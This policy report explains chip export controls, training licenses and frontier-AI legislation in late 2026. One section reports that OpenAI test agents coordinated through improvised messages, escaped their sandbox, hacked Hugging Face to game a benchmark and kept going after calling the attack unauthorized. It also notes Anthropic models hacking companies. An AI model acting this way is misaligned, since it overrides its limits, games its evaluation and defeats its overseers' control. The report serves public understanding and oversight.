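# Keeping advanced AI under human control: chip export controls, licensing of training runs and public understanding

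## Chips, training runs and the three kinds of control proposed

Proposals for keeping people in control of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) mostly take one of three forms. Some would restrict who can buy or use the best AI chips. Some would make companies submit to government oversight before or while they build the largest models. Others would inform the public, so that voters can demand oversight and tell good oversight from bad. The proposals concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. American companies design most of the chips and build many of the leading models, so much of the debate is in Washington, where several bills were pending in early December 2026.

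### How a frontier model is made

An advanced AI model is a neural network, a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, that turn an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. A program finds these numbers by trial and correction, rather than people writing them by hand. It needs data to learn from, algorithms that determine how it learns, and computing power, or "compute", to do the arithmetic.

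*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) divides the work on an AI system into design, training, enhancement and deployment. During design, engineers choose the network's size, shape and training data. The training run then occupies thousands of chips for weeks or months. To train a language model, the program has the network guess the next word in a stretch of text, measures the error, and shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have improved the guess. It repeats this across trillions of words.

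Enhancement means further training on narrower material. People may grade the model's answers, or the model may attempt tasks that a program can score, such as coding problems. Training then strengthens whatever behavior earned a high score. Engineers call this reinforcement learning. Its weakness is that if the model earns a high score by cheating, training strengthens the cheating. In deployment, the company runs many copies of the finished model for its customers. The computing power these copies use is called inference compute.

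The size of a training run has a standard measure, training compute, which is the total number of arithmetic operations in the run. A common rule of thumb is

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens,

where a token is a word or a piece of one. The six comes from counting: for each token, each parameter takes part in about two operations when the network makes its guess and about four when the program works out the correction. Take an invented model with 500 billion parameters and 33 trillion tokens of text. It needs 6 × (5 × 10^11) × (3.3 × 10^13) operations, or about 10^26. Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022 that still serves as a yardstick, can perform about 10^15 such operations a second at best, and perhaps 40 percent of that in practice. A single H100 would need nearly 8,000 years for the job. A cluster of 25,000 would finish in just under four months.

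### Why regulators look to chips

Data, algorithms and finished models are all information, so they are easy to copy and send. The developer of an open-weight model lets anyone download the model file and run it. Chips, by contrast, are physical objects that somebody has to make, ship, house and power.

Sastry and colleagues base their case for governing AI through compute on this difference. A large training run is detectable because it fills a data center and draws a great deal of electricity. Sellers can refuse to supply chips, and governments can order them to refuse. Chips are also countable, so an inspector who knows how many a company has, and how fast they are, can calculate an upper limit on what it could have trained in a given time. Very few firms make the chips. A government could use these properties to see who is training what, steer computing power toward some uses and away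 from others, and enforce a prohibition.

In the same paper, Sastry and colleagues admit that their focus on deep learning, a branch of AI that uses unusually large amounts of computing power, tilts the analysis toward finding compute important. They also note that better algorithms get more from the same chips, that some narrow systems could be dangerous with little compute, and that badly designed controls could intrude on privacy and concentrate power. They disagree among themselves about which controls would be desirable at all.

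Only a few companies make advanced AI chips and the parts and machines needed to produce them. Nvidia designs most of the accelerator chips, the processors built for AI arithmetic, while AMD and Google design competing ones. All three rely on outside factories, mainly those of Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC). Each accelerator needs stacks of very fast memory beside it, and SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States supply nearly all of the most advanced kind. TSMC in turn depends on machines that print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light, and only ASML in the Netherlands sells them. Many more companies are involved after the chips leave the factory. Server makers assemble them, cloud companies install them, and many AI developers rent time on them over a network. A government can therefore block a buyer more easily by restricting ASML's sales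 than by restricting the many companies that rent out computing power.

### What losing control could mean

People use "loss of control" to describe quite different events. The most familiar is misuse, such as a criminal gang or a government using a model to write an attack on a hospital's network. In that case people still control the system, but they are the wrong people. A system can also do something that nobody asked it to do. The extreme case concerns superintelligence, AI that exceeds human ability across most intellectual tasks, where the fear is that people could no longer correct the system or switch it off.

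People in the AI industry disagree about the extreme case. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, said in 2025 that there was a one in four chance of AI's future going "really, really badly", a figure that is his personal judgment and not based on an experiment. The computer scientist Stuart Russell compares the pursuit of superintelligence to Russian roulette. Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reports both remarks. Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta have played down talk of runaway AI, according to Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026).

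There is now a well-documented case of AI systems acting outside their instructions. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could find and exploit flaws in software. The models worked as agents, carrying out long tasks step by step with software tools, and OpenAI had meant to keep them off the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents working on separate tasks left one another messages through a shared internal system, pooled what they found, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

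As far as the records show, the agents were trying to raise their score on a test. The test had 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed on their improvised message board. Agents that were stuck looked for the answers elsewhere. Most already had the correct answer but kept attacking because they misunderstood how the grading worked, so the intrusion gained them nothing. OpenAI also found that an earlier training run had reinforced similar cheating, which may have made the behavior more likely.

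Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16 without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI made the connection on July 20 and announced it the next day. In late May, one of its teams had noticed an agent with forbidden internet access, but the managers who handled a related security problem in early July did not understand what the agents were doing.

OpenAI had lowered the models' safeguards for the test and assigned them to break into software, so a skeptic can fairly say that the agents did the kind of work they were assigned, but on the wrong target. Yet at one point in their written reasoning, the agents called the attack on Hugging Face arguably unauthorized, and the attack continued. Most of the public detail comes from OpenAI, the company at fault. The research groups METR and Redwood Research published a separate 91-page analysis, but Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on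 how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI had requested it and limited it to the week of July 7 to 13.

Other companies' disclosures make it harder to treat the episode as one firm's bad luck. On July 30, Anthropic reported that its models had hacked three companies during security tests, after a misunderstanding with a testing partner left the test environment connected to the internet (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Anthropic later added a fourth case, and Meta disclosed an incident of its own.

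The July break-in, which OpenAI called a "warning shot", also gave Congress a specific incident to legislate about. Lawmakers introduced several bills on the safety of frontier models within days of OpenAI's announcement, although they had started drafting some of them earlier.

### Three aims under one word

"Control" in these debates covers three aims: keeping advanced AI from a rival state (in practice mostly China), keeping AI companies answerable to someone outside the company, and keeping AI systems themselves under human direction.

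A policy can achieve one of these and do nothing for the others. A perfect ban on selling chips to China would not have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, which came from an American company's own research. A rule that applied only to public releases would not have prevented it either, because OpenAI did not intend to release the internal model that was mainly responsible. A developer could publish every report the law requires, pass its audits, and still build something its engineers cannot reliably steer. And a system that obeys its operators perfectly is still dangerous if they are a hostile army or a handful of executives who answer to nobody.

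The aims can also conflict. President Donald Trump presents AI as a race with China that has no second place, and on that view anything that slows American developers helps China. But the idea of a race can also support the opposite conclusion, because if chip export controls hold China back, American companies have time to slow down and test. Much of the disagreement over domestic rules depends on the factual question of whether the controls do hold China back.

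Five positions have formed around these aims.

- Advanced chips should stay out of rival states' reach, and to that end the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group, asks for stronger export controls and mandatory technology for checking where a chip is.
- Nobody should train the most powerful models without the government's permission, and some who hold this view, among them Senator Bernie Sanders, would forbid superintelligence altogether.
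- Developers should be free to train without a permit but should have to disclose risks, report incidents, admit independent auditors and obey emergency orders, which is roughly the scheme of the FRONTIER Act, a House bill that Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) summarizes.
- Oversight will be poor unless the public understands what it is overseeing, a view with some support in OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework*, which would leave the large choices to democratic processes "informed by a robust understanding of frontier capabilities".
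- Restrictions on chips and training cost more than they are worth, because they slow a useful technology, favor the firms that can afford lawyers, and push rivals to build chips of their own.

### The White House accord and the new Congress

Federal AI policy in late 2026 relies largely on promises. In June, Trump ordered a voluntary arrangement for the government to examine frontier models before release. The process was confidential, and in September Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) urged him to publish the framework behind it.

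On September 29, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, his preferred name for AI, with six executives: Amodei, Huang, Zuckerberg, Sundar Pichai of Google, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI. The heads of Microsoft and AMD and the founder of Amazon attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*.

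*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the four layers of checking that the accord calls for. Companies are to monitor their models' capabilities and behavior during training as well as deployment, and make sure the models do not hack into systems in unintended ways. An internal team checks that this monitoring works, and an independent outside auditor checks it again. A committee of independent directors receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems reported.

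These checks are to start in training, before a company releases a model. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it contains no penalties and leaves open who chooses the auditors and what standards they apply, as NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control': Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement* (2026) points out. Some of the measures were already company practice, according to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. CNA reports in *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) that at a meeting on December 3 the companies agreed to have an internal team and an outside auditor by December 31 and minimum internal standards by January 31, 2027, with the board committees aiming to meet by that day too. Outsiders can check whether the companies meet these dates, but an auditor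 who is picked by the company and applies the company's own standard would still hold it only weakly accountable.

The accord says that it may make sense "over time" to turn its steps into law, but Congress may act sooner. Democrats won both chambers in November and take over in January, though Trump can still veto bills. The pending bills range from audits and incident reports to a ban on superintelligence, and there is no consensus on which ideas to keep. Chip restrictions could advance sooner than any of these bills. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the leaders of both parties in the House have backed adding such restrictions to the annual defense bill before the end of the year.

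## The case for keeping advanced chips from rival states

Supporters of chip export controls argue that training or running the most capable AI models requires large numbers of advanced chips, and that the United States and its allies control the supply. They say these countries can stay ahead of China by refusing to sell it the chips. A lead would give them time to test one system before building the next, and something to offer in negotiations.

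Most officials and lawmakers argue only for having a lead in AI over rival states, on military grounds. The idea of using that lead to slow development comes mainly from people who worry about losing control of AI.

### From a lead in chips to a lead in time

A developer with a tenth as many chips of the same kind has to train for ten times as long or settle for a smaller training run. Better algorithms reduce the arithmetic needed, but the side with more chips can use them too. Chips also matter after training, because a government that stole a finished model would still need enough chips to run a hundred thousand copies of it.

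*Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) is the newest rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that writes and enforces export controls. BIS justifies the rule by arguing that a rival with enough computing power could train and run models that help it develop weapons of mass destruction, coordinate cyber-espionage and spread disinformation.

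Supporters want to restrict chipmaking machines as well as chips, because China would make its own accelerators sooner if it could buy ASML's best machines. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that Senator Elizabeth Warren called for both restrictions ahead of a December hearing: "Don't send chips to China, don't send equipment to make those chips to China."

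A simple calculation shows how an advantage in chips becomes a lead in time. Suppose that both sides multiply their training compute by *g* every year, and that the leader has *R* times as much as the follower. The follower reaches the leader's present level after

lead in years = log *R* ÷ log *g*.

With invented values of *R* = 10 and *g* = 4, the lead is about 1.7 years. If smuggling halves the advantage, so that *R* = 5, the lead shrinks to about 1.2 years. A leaky control can therefore still be worth having. But stricter controls have a limited effect, because doubling the advantage from 10 to 20 adds only half a year. The formula leaves out stolen secrets and any difference in the quality of the two sides' algorithms.

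In a 2025 essay, *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei of Anthropic argued that well-enforced export controls could give democracies a lead of one or two years. They could use part of that time to get interpretability methods working before they built much more powerful systems. These methods try to show what is happening inside a neural network, including whether a model is deceiving its engineers. His earlier essay, *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), argued that a lead would also give democracies bargaining power. A coalition of democracies would secure the lead partly by blocking rivals' access to chips and chipmaking equipment, then offer other countries a share of AI's benefits in return for their support. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, so it stands to gain from the controls he recommends.

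The weak point is the assumption that anyone would use the lead to slow down. Export controls do not oblige an American company to do so, and it may worry more about an American competitor two months behind than about a Chinese one two years behind. Supporters who want caution therefore also need domestic rules or an agreement among companies. The bargaining argument also assumes that China would rather make a deal than try to catch up using its own chips.

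### The rules from 2022 to 2025

An export license is government permission to send a controlled item abroad or pass it on once it is there. For sales to China, the outcome often depends mainly on which review policy the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applies. BIS almost always refuses applications under a "presumption of denial" but may approve them under "case-by-case review."

On October 7, 2022, BIS began to require export licenses for advanced AI chips, computers that contain them, and certain chipmaking equipment (BIS, *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items*, 2023). The chip rule applied only to powerful processors that could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia responded by selling China the A800 and H800, which calculated about as fast as its best chips but had slower links.

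In October 2023 BIS removed the link-speed test and judged chips mainly by their computing power. The new version kept the license requirements for all of China and aimed to close loopholes, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*. It also required a license to send chips to a third country for an entity headquartered in China.

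BIS next extended the controls to the supply chain. In December 2024 it restricted the fast memory that sits beside an accelerator. Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules* (2024) explains that BIS wanted to delay China's development of advanced AI and impair its domestic chip industry. A month later, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) addressed the risk that contract factories would unknowingly make restricted chips for Chinese designers. It required factories to presume that an advanced processor was restricted unless they could show otherwise.

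The Biden administration's last rule, the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, was much broader. It would have required licenses for advanced chips worldwide. Close allies would have faced few limits and most other countries would have faced caps, while countries under a US arms embargo would have remained shut out. The rule also covered the weights of some advanced models, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Companies had until May 15 to comply with most of it, but that month, after protests from industry and allied governments, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

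Meanwhile, Chinese companies had found a legal way around the earlier controls, which kept them from buying the best chips but apparently not from renting them in other countries. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) recounts that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of AI chips. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank, judged that Alibaba and ByteDance had mainly used Nvidia chips in Southeast Asian data centers to train their most advanced models. Representative John Moolenaar, a Republican who supports closing this route, said that such data centers were fueling the Chinese Communist Party's AI ambitions, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. House passes bill*.

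### How BIS measures a chip

Since 2023, BIS has used a measure called total processing performance (TPP). The formula is

TPP = 2 × (multiply-and-add steps per second, in trillions) × (bit length of the numbers).

The factor of 2 is there because multiplying and adding count as two operations. The bit length is the number of binary digits the chip uses for each number. Chips work faster on shorter numbers, so multiplying by the bit length stops a maker from changing a chip's score just by quoting its speed at a different bit length.

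Nvidia's data sheet for the H100 lists 3,958 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers. That figure is based on a shortcut that lets the chip skip half the numbers in a calculation. BIS does not count the shortcut, which leaves 1,979 trillion operations a second and a TPP of 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. The H200 has the same processor with more and faster memory, so its TPP is the same. The B200, from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, performs about 4,500 trillion operations a second without the shortcut, for a TPP of about 36,000.

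The table compares these chips, and AMD's MI325X, with the limits in the two 2026 rules. Memory bandwidth is how fast a chip can move data to and from its memory, in gigabytes per second (GB/s). The bandwidth figures come from the manufacturers.

| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth | Below both January limits (21,000 TPP and 6,500 GB/s)? | Chips needed to exceed 12 million TPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
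| Nvidia H100 | 15,832 | 3,350 GB/s | Yes | 758 |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,832 | 4,800 GB/s | Yes | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 6,000 GB/s | Yes | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | about 8,000 GB/s | No | 334 |

### January 2026: some chips for China

On January 15, 2026, BIS switched from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review for licenses to export chips below both limits from the United States to China or Macau. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) names the H200 and MI325X as examples of these chips and keeps the presumption of denial for the B200 and any other chip above either limit.

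To qualify, the exporter must certify that the sale will not delay orders from American customers or divert factory capacity from them. The total computing power of a chip model sold to China also may not exceed half of what American customers have received of that model since its launch. If Nvidia had delivered a million H200s in the United States, it could send at most 500,000 to China. That would still be enough for twenty clusters of 25,000 chips, each of which could train a very large AI model in a few months.

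The buyer also may not be a military or intelligence user, and it must screen anyone who will use the chips over a network. The exporter must give BIS a list of intended remote users from China and seven other places, including Russia and Iran. If the buyer rents the chips out, it needs BIS's approval to pass the weights of a model trained on them to any recipient not named in the application. An independent American laboratory must test a sample from each shipment inside the United States, so a chip made in Taiwan has to pass through the United States on its way to China.

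BIS defended the change as a way to maintain American technological superiority, which supporters of stricter controls also want, but the two sides disagree about how to do it. BIS tried to protect the lead by letting China buy a limited number of chips one generation behind the best. Supporters of full denial answer that the lead depends on total computing power, and that enough older chips can do the work of fewer new ones. Although BIS allowed the sales, Nvidia told investors in November that it had stopped selling licensed H200s to China, according to Eastland.

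### November 2026: renting counts too

The November 19, 2026 rule on rented computing power requires a license to send advanced chips to a foreign data center if the sender has "knowledge" that the center provides, or will provide, more than 12 million TPP to companies based in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. A company counts as Chinese if its ultimate parent is headquartered in China, so a Chinese company's Singapore subsidiary also counts. BIS will review applications case by case.

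It takes 758 H100s to exceed the threshold (12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 = 757.96), or five of Nvidia's 72-chip B200 racks. At 40 percent of the 8-bit speed given above, 758 H100s would need more than five years for a training run of 10^26 operations, and about twice as long with 16-bit numbers, which the chip processes half as fast. A Chinese company could therefore rent enough chips to do research and serve a modest number of customers, but not enough at one site to train a frontier model. The abandoned AI Diffusion Rule would have let a customer buy more than twice as much computing power each year without a license.

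An operator cannot avoid the limit by splitting a customer's work between connected buildings, because BIS adds up the capacity of "linked data centers", meaning sites networked to share work and data as a single system. A large training run across several sites needs such links, but running many separate copies of a finished model does not. A customer therefore seems able to run those copies legally by renting a little capacity from each of several unconnected operators. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) notes that the rule also does not clearly settle whether an operator should add together the shares of several small Chinese customers.

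Chip suppliers do much of the enforcement. A supplier has to find out how a data center screens its customers and who owns them. If the data center won't answer, BIS presumes that the supplier knew about the forbidden use, unless the supplier resolves the doubt before shipping. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) points out that the rule also covers indirect service, such as when a data center rents chips to a Malaysian company that trains models for a Chinese one.

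Data centers that already sold "significant" computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license. A pending application on that date is not enough. The rule does not define "significant" here, although the 12 million threshold is the obvious guess.

BIS exempts computing power that customers use only for commercial recommender systems, the programs that choose which products or videos to show someone, if the supplier reports the arrangement. Systems that generate text, pictures or software do not qualify. The exemption spares some of the ordinary business of Chinese shopping and social media companies, but it also requires somebody to check that a customer who rents chips to rank videos is not training a language model on them.

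The rule also requires a license for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the user is, because BIS sees a high risk that the chips will move on to forbidden buyers. Companies with an American parent are exempt if their suppliers file monthly reports. Some summaries, including Holland & Knight's, add the United Arab Emirates to the list. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) attributes the difference to a July 2026 rule that set separate terms for the Emirates, under which BIS presumes that it will approve any license required.

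The rule does not cover data centers inside the United States, because the chips in them are not exports. The Carnegie Endowment thinks Chinese companies probably rent there too, but most likely prefer other countries because Washington can gather intelligence more easily at home.

### Whether BIS may regulate rented computing

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets BIS regulate the export, reexport and in-country transfer of goods, software and technology. A company that rents time on a remote chip receives the results of a calculation but not the chip. BIS advised in 2009, and again in 2014, that its rules did not cover providing computing power in this way, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Before BIS issued the new rule, Export Law Blog's *BIS Considers Imposing Export Controls on Remote Access* argued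 that such a rule would depart from longstanding policy rather than simply close a loophole.

BIS seems to have written the November rule with this objection in mind. The rule requires a license for the hardware rather than the rental service. For new shipments this is close to ordinary export control, since BIS already asks who will use a chip and for what. The Carnegie Endowment wrote in May that BIS could restrict foreign data centers by attaching conditions to chip export licenses, and that it had chosen not to.

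Chips already abroad are a harder case. BIS treats a change from a permitted use to a forbidden one as an in-country transfer, even if the chip stays in the same rack and the same company operates it. The export regulations give this reading some support, because they define such a transfer as a change in an item's end use or end user. But the data center's operator may be a foreign company that never dealt with the American exporter, and the only change may be in who sends it work over a network. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) doubts that BIS clearly has authority for every part of the rule, and notes that the rule does not identify which prohibition the 90-day licenses would lift.

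In its most aggressive claim, BIS now says that the words "for an entity" in its 2023 rule always covered chips in a data center where a Chinese company used more than half the computing power. It says companies that broke this rule should report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls such claims about earlier arrangements "significant but contestable". A data center operator accused of breaking the 2023 rule could reply that BIS had told the industry since 2009 that renting out computing power was not an export.

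Congress could settle much of this by passing the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS regulate remote access. The House passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 on January 12, 2026, as Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) reports. It had not become law by early December. The bill would give BIS the power to write rules against renting chips but would not itself forbid it, as Americans for Responsible Innovation stresses in its letter supporting the bill, *Remote Access Security Act Letter to Senate* (2026).

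The House text of the Remote Access Security Act defines remote access broadly enough to include software used over the internet. A Senate version limits the power to regulate remote access to cloud infrastructure and foreign persons "of concern", according to *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief from IAPS, a think tank that wants to spare low-risk software services. BIS lobbied for the bill before issuing its own rule, which makes it harder for the agency to argue that it always had the authority.

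### The bills in the defense package

BIS can undo its own rules, as it did when it opened the way for H200 sales. Members of Congress who support stricter controls therefore want to write them into law. They have attached three bills to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense bill: the AI OVERWATCH Act, the MATCH Act and the Chip Security Act. The Chip Security Act would require a way to track advanced chips after export.

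The AI OVERWATCH Act has changed since it was introduced in the House. The original version would make the Commerce Department notify Congress at least 30 days before approving certain chip licenses for China, and Congress could block a license by passing a joint resolution. A committee approved that version by 42 votes to 2 in January, according to *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026). A president can veto such a resolution, so Congress would usually need two-thirds of both chambers to stop a sale the president wanted.

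The version in the defense bill, which Warren sponsors with Republican Senator Jim Banks, is more direct. It would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months, Eastland reports. Trump already opposes selling those chips to China, so the ban would change little at first, but he could no longer reverse the policy on his own during that time. The White House helped draft a part of the bill that restricts Chinese use of American chips in overseas data centers, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). Depending on its final wording, that part could give the November rule the legal basis that critics say it lacks.

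American companies complain that when Washington stops them from selling chipmaking machines to China, Dutch and Japanese competitors can take the orders. The proposed MATCH Act would tell the administration to first negotiate common limits with allied governments. If the talks fail, the United States would apply its own limits to foreign companies such as ASML and Tokyo Electron. An earlier draft would have banned these companies from repairing restricted machines that Chinese factories already own, but negotiators softened this to a requirement for American permission. ASML expects about 20 percent of this year's revenue to come from China, so the Dutch government has good reason to resist.

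The GAIN AI Act, another Banks proposal, failed a year earlier. It would have required American chipmakers to serve customers in the United States before selling advanced chips to China. Nvidia lobbied against it with support from the White House, and negotiators left it out of the December 2025 defense bill, as MeriTalk's *NDAA Drops AI Moratorium, TMF Renewal, but Packs Major Cyber Provisions* reports. The January 2026 rule adopted a milder version, requiring exporters to certify that sales to China would not delay American orders.

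The new defense bill had not passed by December 4, 2026. *US House passes defense authorization bill* (Gungor and Guldogan, 2026) reports that the House approved its version in July by 216 votes to 212, while Democrats blocked the Senate's. Unnamed people cited by Eastland say that House and Senate leaders have since agreed to include all three chip measures in the final text, and that Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose consent they needed, gave it on December 3. Congress had not yet published the text, and both chambers still had to vote on it before Trump could sign it. The sponsors chose this bill for their measures because Congress has passed a defense bill every year for half a century.

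## The case for requiring permission to train, or forbidding it

Export controls leave American companies free to train whatever they like at home. People who worry mainly about losing control of AI see this as the larger gap, and they want the government to step in before a developer finishes training a very powerful model. Some would require a license for large training runs, while others would ban them temporarily or permanently.

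### Why release may be too late

A rule that applies only at release doesn't cover anything that goes wrong earlier, such as the Hugging Face break-in. Companies also use unreleased models for their own work, including developing the next model. A model that deceived its engineers could tamper with that work long before the model was released.

The break-in is a stronger argument for supervising training and internal use than for requiring a permit before training begins. A regulator approving the run in advance would have had no model to examine, though it could have required a properly sealed test environment and a way to detect escapes.

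Release can also be impossible to undo. A company can switch off a model that runs on its own servers, but nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it, or weights that a thief has copied. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart, Korinek and colleagues, 2023) calls this the proliferation problem and describes two others that make it worse: dangerous capabilities can appear without warning, sometimes after release, and developers do not know how to stop people from misusing a model that has them.

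### Why companies may not stop alone

Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic have promised to stop if their models become too dangerous, according to statements quoted by the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. These promises are weak because each company decides for itself when its models are too dangerous, and has to decide while its competitors carry on.

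In 2023, more than 1,000 scientists and industry figures signed an open letter asking AI labs to pause for at least six months, and asking governments to impose a moratorium if the labs refused. The labs did not pause, and governments did not impose a moratorium. Elon Musk, who signed the letter, founded xAI the same year. By 2026, the heads of some leading labs were saying they would slow down if others did. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* collects their remarks. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in January that he would support a pause if he knew other companies and countries would pause too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said in February that he was "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down, on a similar condition.

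Amodei went further in September in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, for companies to coordinate the pace of development, and for governments to cooperate across borders. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. A company can admit evaluators without falling far behind its competitors, but if it slows down alone it could lose the race. Competitors who agree to slow down may also break antitrust law, which is another reason to want the government to order the slowdown.

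A small example shows what such an order would have to do. Suppose a company values the outcomes at 3 if it and its competitor both pause, 2 if it races while the competitor pauses, 1 if both race, and 0 if it pauses alone. If it believes the competitor will pause with probability *p*, then

value of pausing = 3*p*, and value of racing = 2*p* + (1 − *p*) = *p* + 1.

Pausing is better whenever *p* is above one half, so inspections that let each company see what the other is doing might be enough. But if racing alone is worth 4 rather than 2, the value of racing becomes 3*p* + 1, and the company should race whatever it expects the competitor to do. Only a penalty would then change its decision. Hassabis and Amodei talk as if they were in the first situation, but supporters of a legal requirement would rather not depend on that being true.

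### How a training license would work

Altman asked senators in May 2023 for an agency that could grant and revoke licenses for the most capable models. Two months later, Anderljung and colleagues, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind staff, suggested that a government might require a license to deploy a frontier model widely, and perhaps to develop one. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would write a version of this into law.

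1. The developer checks whether it needs a license. Most proposals go by training compute, because a developer can calculate it before the run starts, when it cannot yet know what the model will be able to do. Whether compute is a good guide to danger is a separate dispute.
2. The developer submits a plan. Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that the Sanders-Casar bill would require "pre-development plans". A useful plan would cover the size of the run, the location of the chips, the training data, the protection of the weights against theft, and the test results that would make the developer stop.
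3. The regulator judges the plan. It has to rely on inspections, the developer's record, and tests of earlier or smaller models. Engineers can predict fairly well how accurately a larger model will guess the next word. They are much worse at predicting whether it will be able to help design a pathogen.
4. Evaluators test the model during the run. The developer saves copies of the parameters at intervals, known as checkpoints, and evaluators look for dangerous capabilities and for signs that people cannot control the model. They have to push each checkpoint to do its best at a dangerous task, as a determined criminal would, or the result will understate the danger. Anderljung and colleagues want outside experts to take part.
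5. The regulator decides whether the run may continue, and later whether the developer may release the model. Under a license the developer has to show that the model is safe enough. Without one, the government usually has to show that it is dangerous.
6. The license comes with conditions. The regulator might limit what the company does with the model internally, restrict the first customers, require reports of incidents, and order new tests whenever the developer trains the model further.
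7. The regulator can suspend or withdraw the license after an incident or a breach. A developer can halt a training run or switch off a hosted model quickly, but it cannot retrieve weights it has published, so an open release needs the most careful decision.

American drug law also requires permission twice, once before a company tests a drug on people and again before the company sells it. But a drug trial measures patients' health directly, whereas a test of an AI model shows what the model did during the test, and some models can detect that they are being tested. Licensing also needs an agency that can do this work well without becoming too close to the companies, and critics of licensing doubt that an agency could.

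Anderljung and colleagues wanted to reserve licenses for activities with a real chance of large-scale harm where other methods looked inadequate. They warned that strict rules could be excessive for the models of 2023.

People who want a pause doubt that any regulator can yet carry out the third and fourth steps. They argue that if nobody knows how to tell a controllable model from an uncontrollable one, a license is little evidence that a model is safe, and it is sensible to wait until somebody knows how. Supporters of licensing reply that developers and regulators learn how to test powerful models partly by building and testing them.

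A ban on superintelligence goes further than licensing because no developer could get permission to build it, however good its plan. Supporters of a ban disagree about whether it should ever end. In its *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025), the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, called for a prohibition until scientists broadly agreed that superintelligence could be safe and the public strongly supported building it. Sanders and Casar would make the ban permanent.

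### The Hawley-Blumenthal bill

In 2023, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed a licensing body for sophisticated general-purpose models. Their later bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938), would require less. It would give the Energy Department 90 days to set up a testing program for AI systems trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers would have to take part and, on request, hand over code, training data, weights and details of the training.

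The bill would make testing compulsory rather than require a license. It forbids a developer to deploy such a system unless the developer cooperates with the testing. To "deploy" means to give someone outside the company access, so training and internal use could continue. The department would send the developer a formal report on the risks, but a developer that had cooperated could release the model however bad the report was.

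Under the bill, a company that refused to cooperate or deployed a system anyway would pay at least $1 million a day, with no maximum. A year-long violation would cost at least $365 million.

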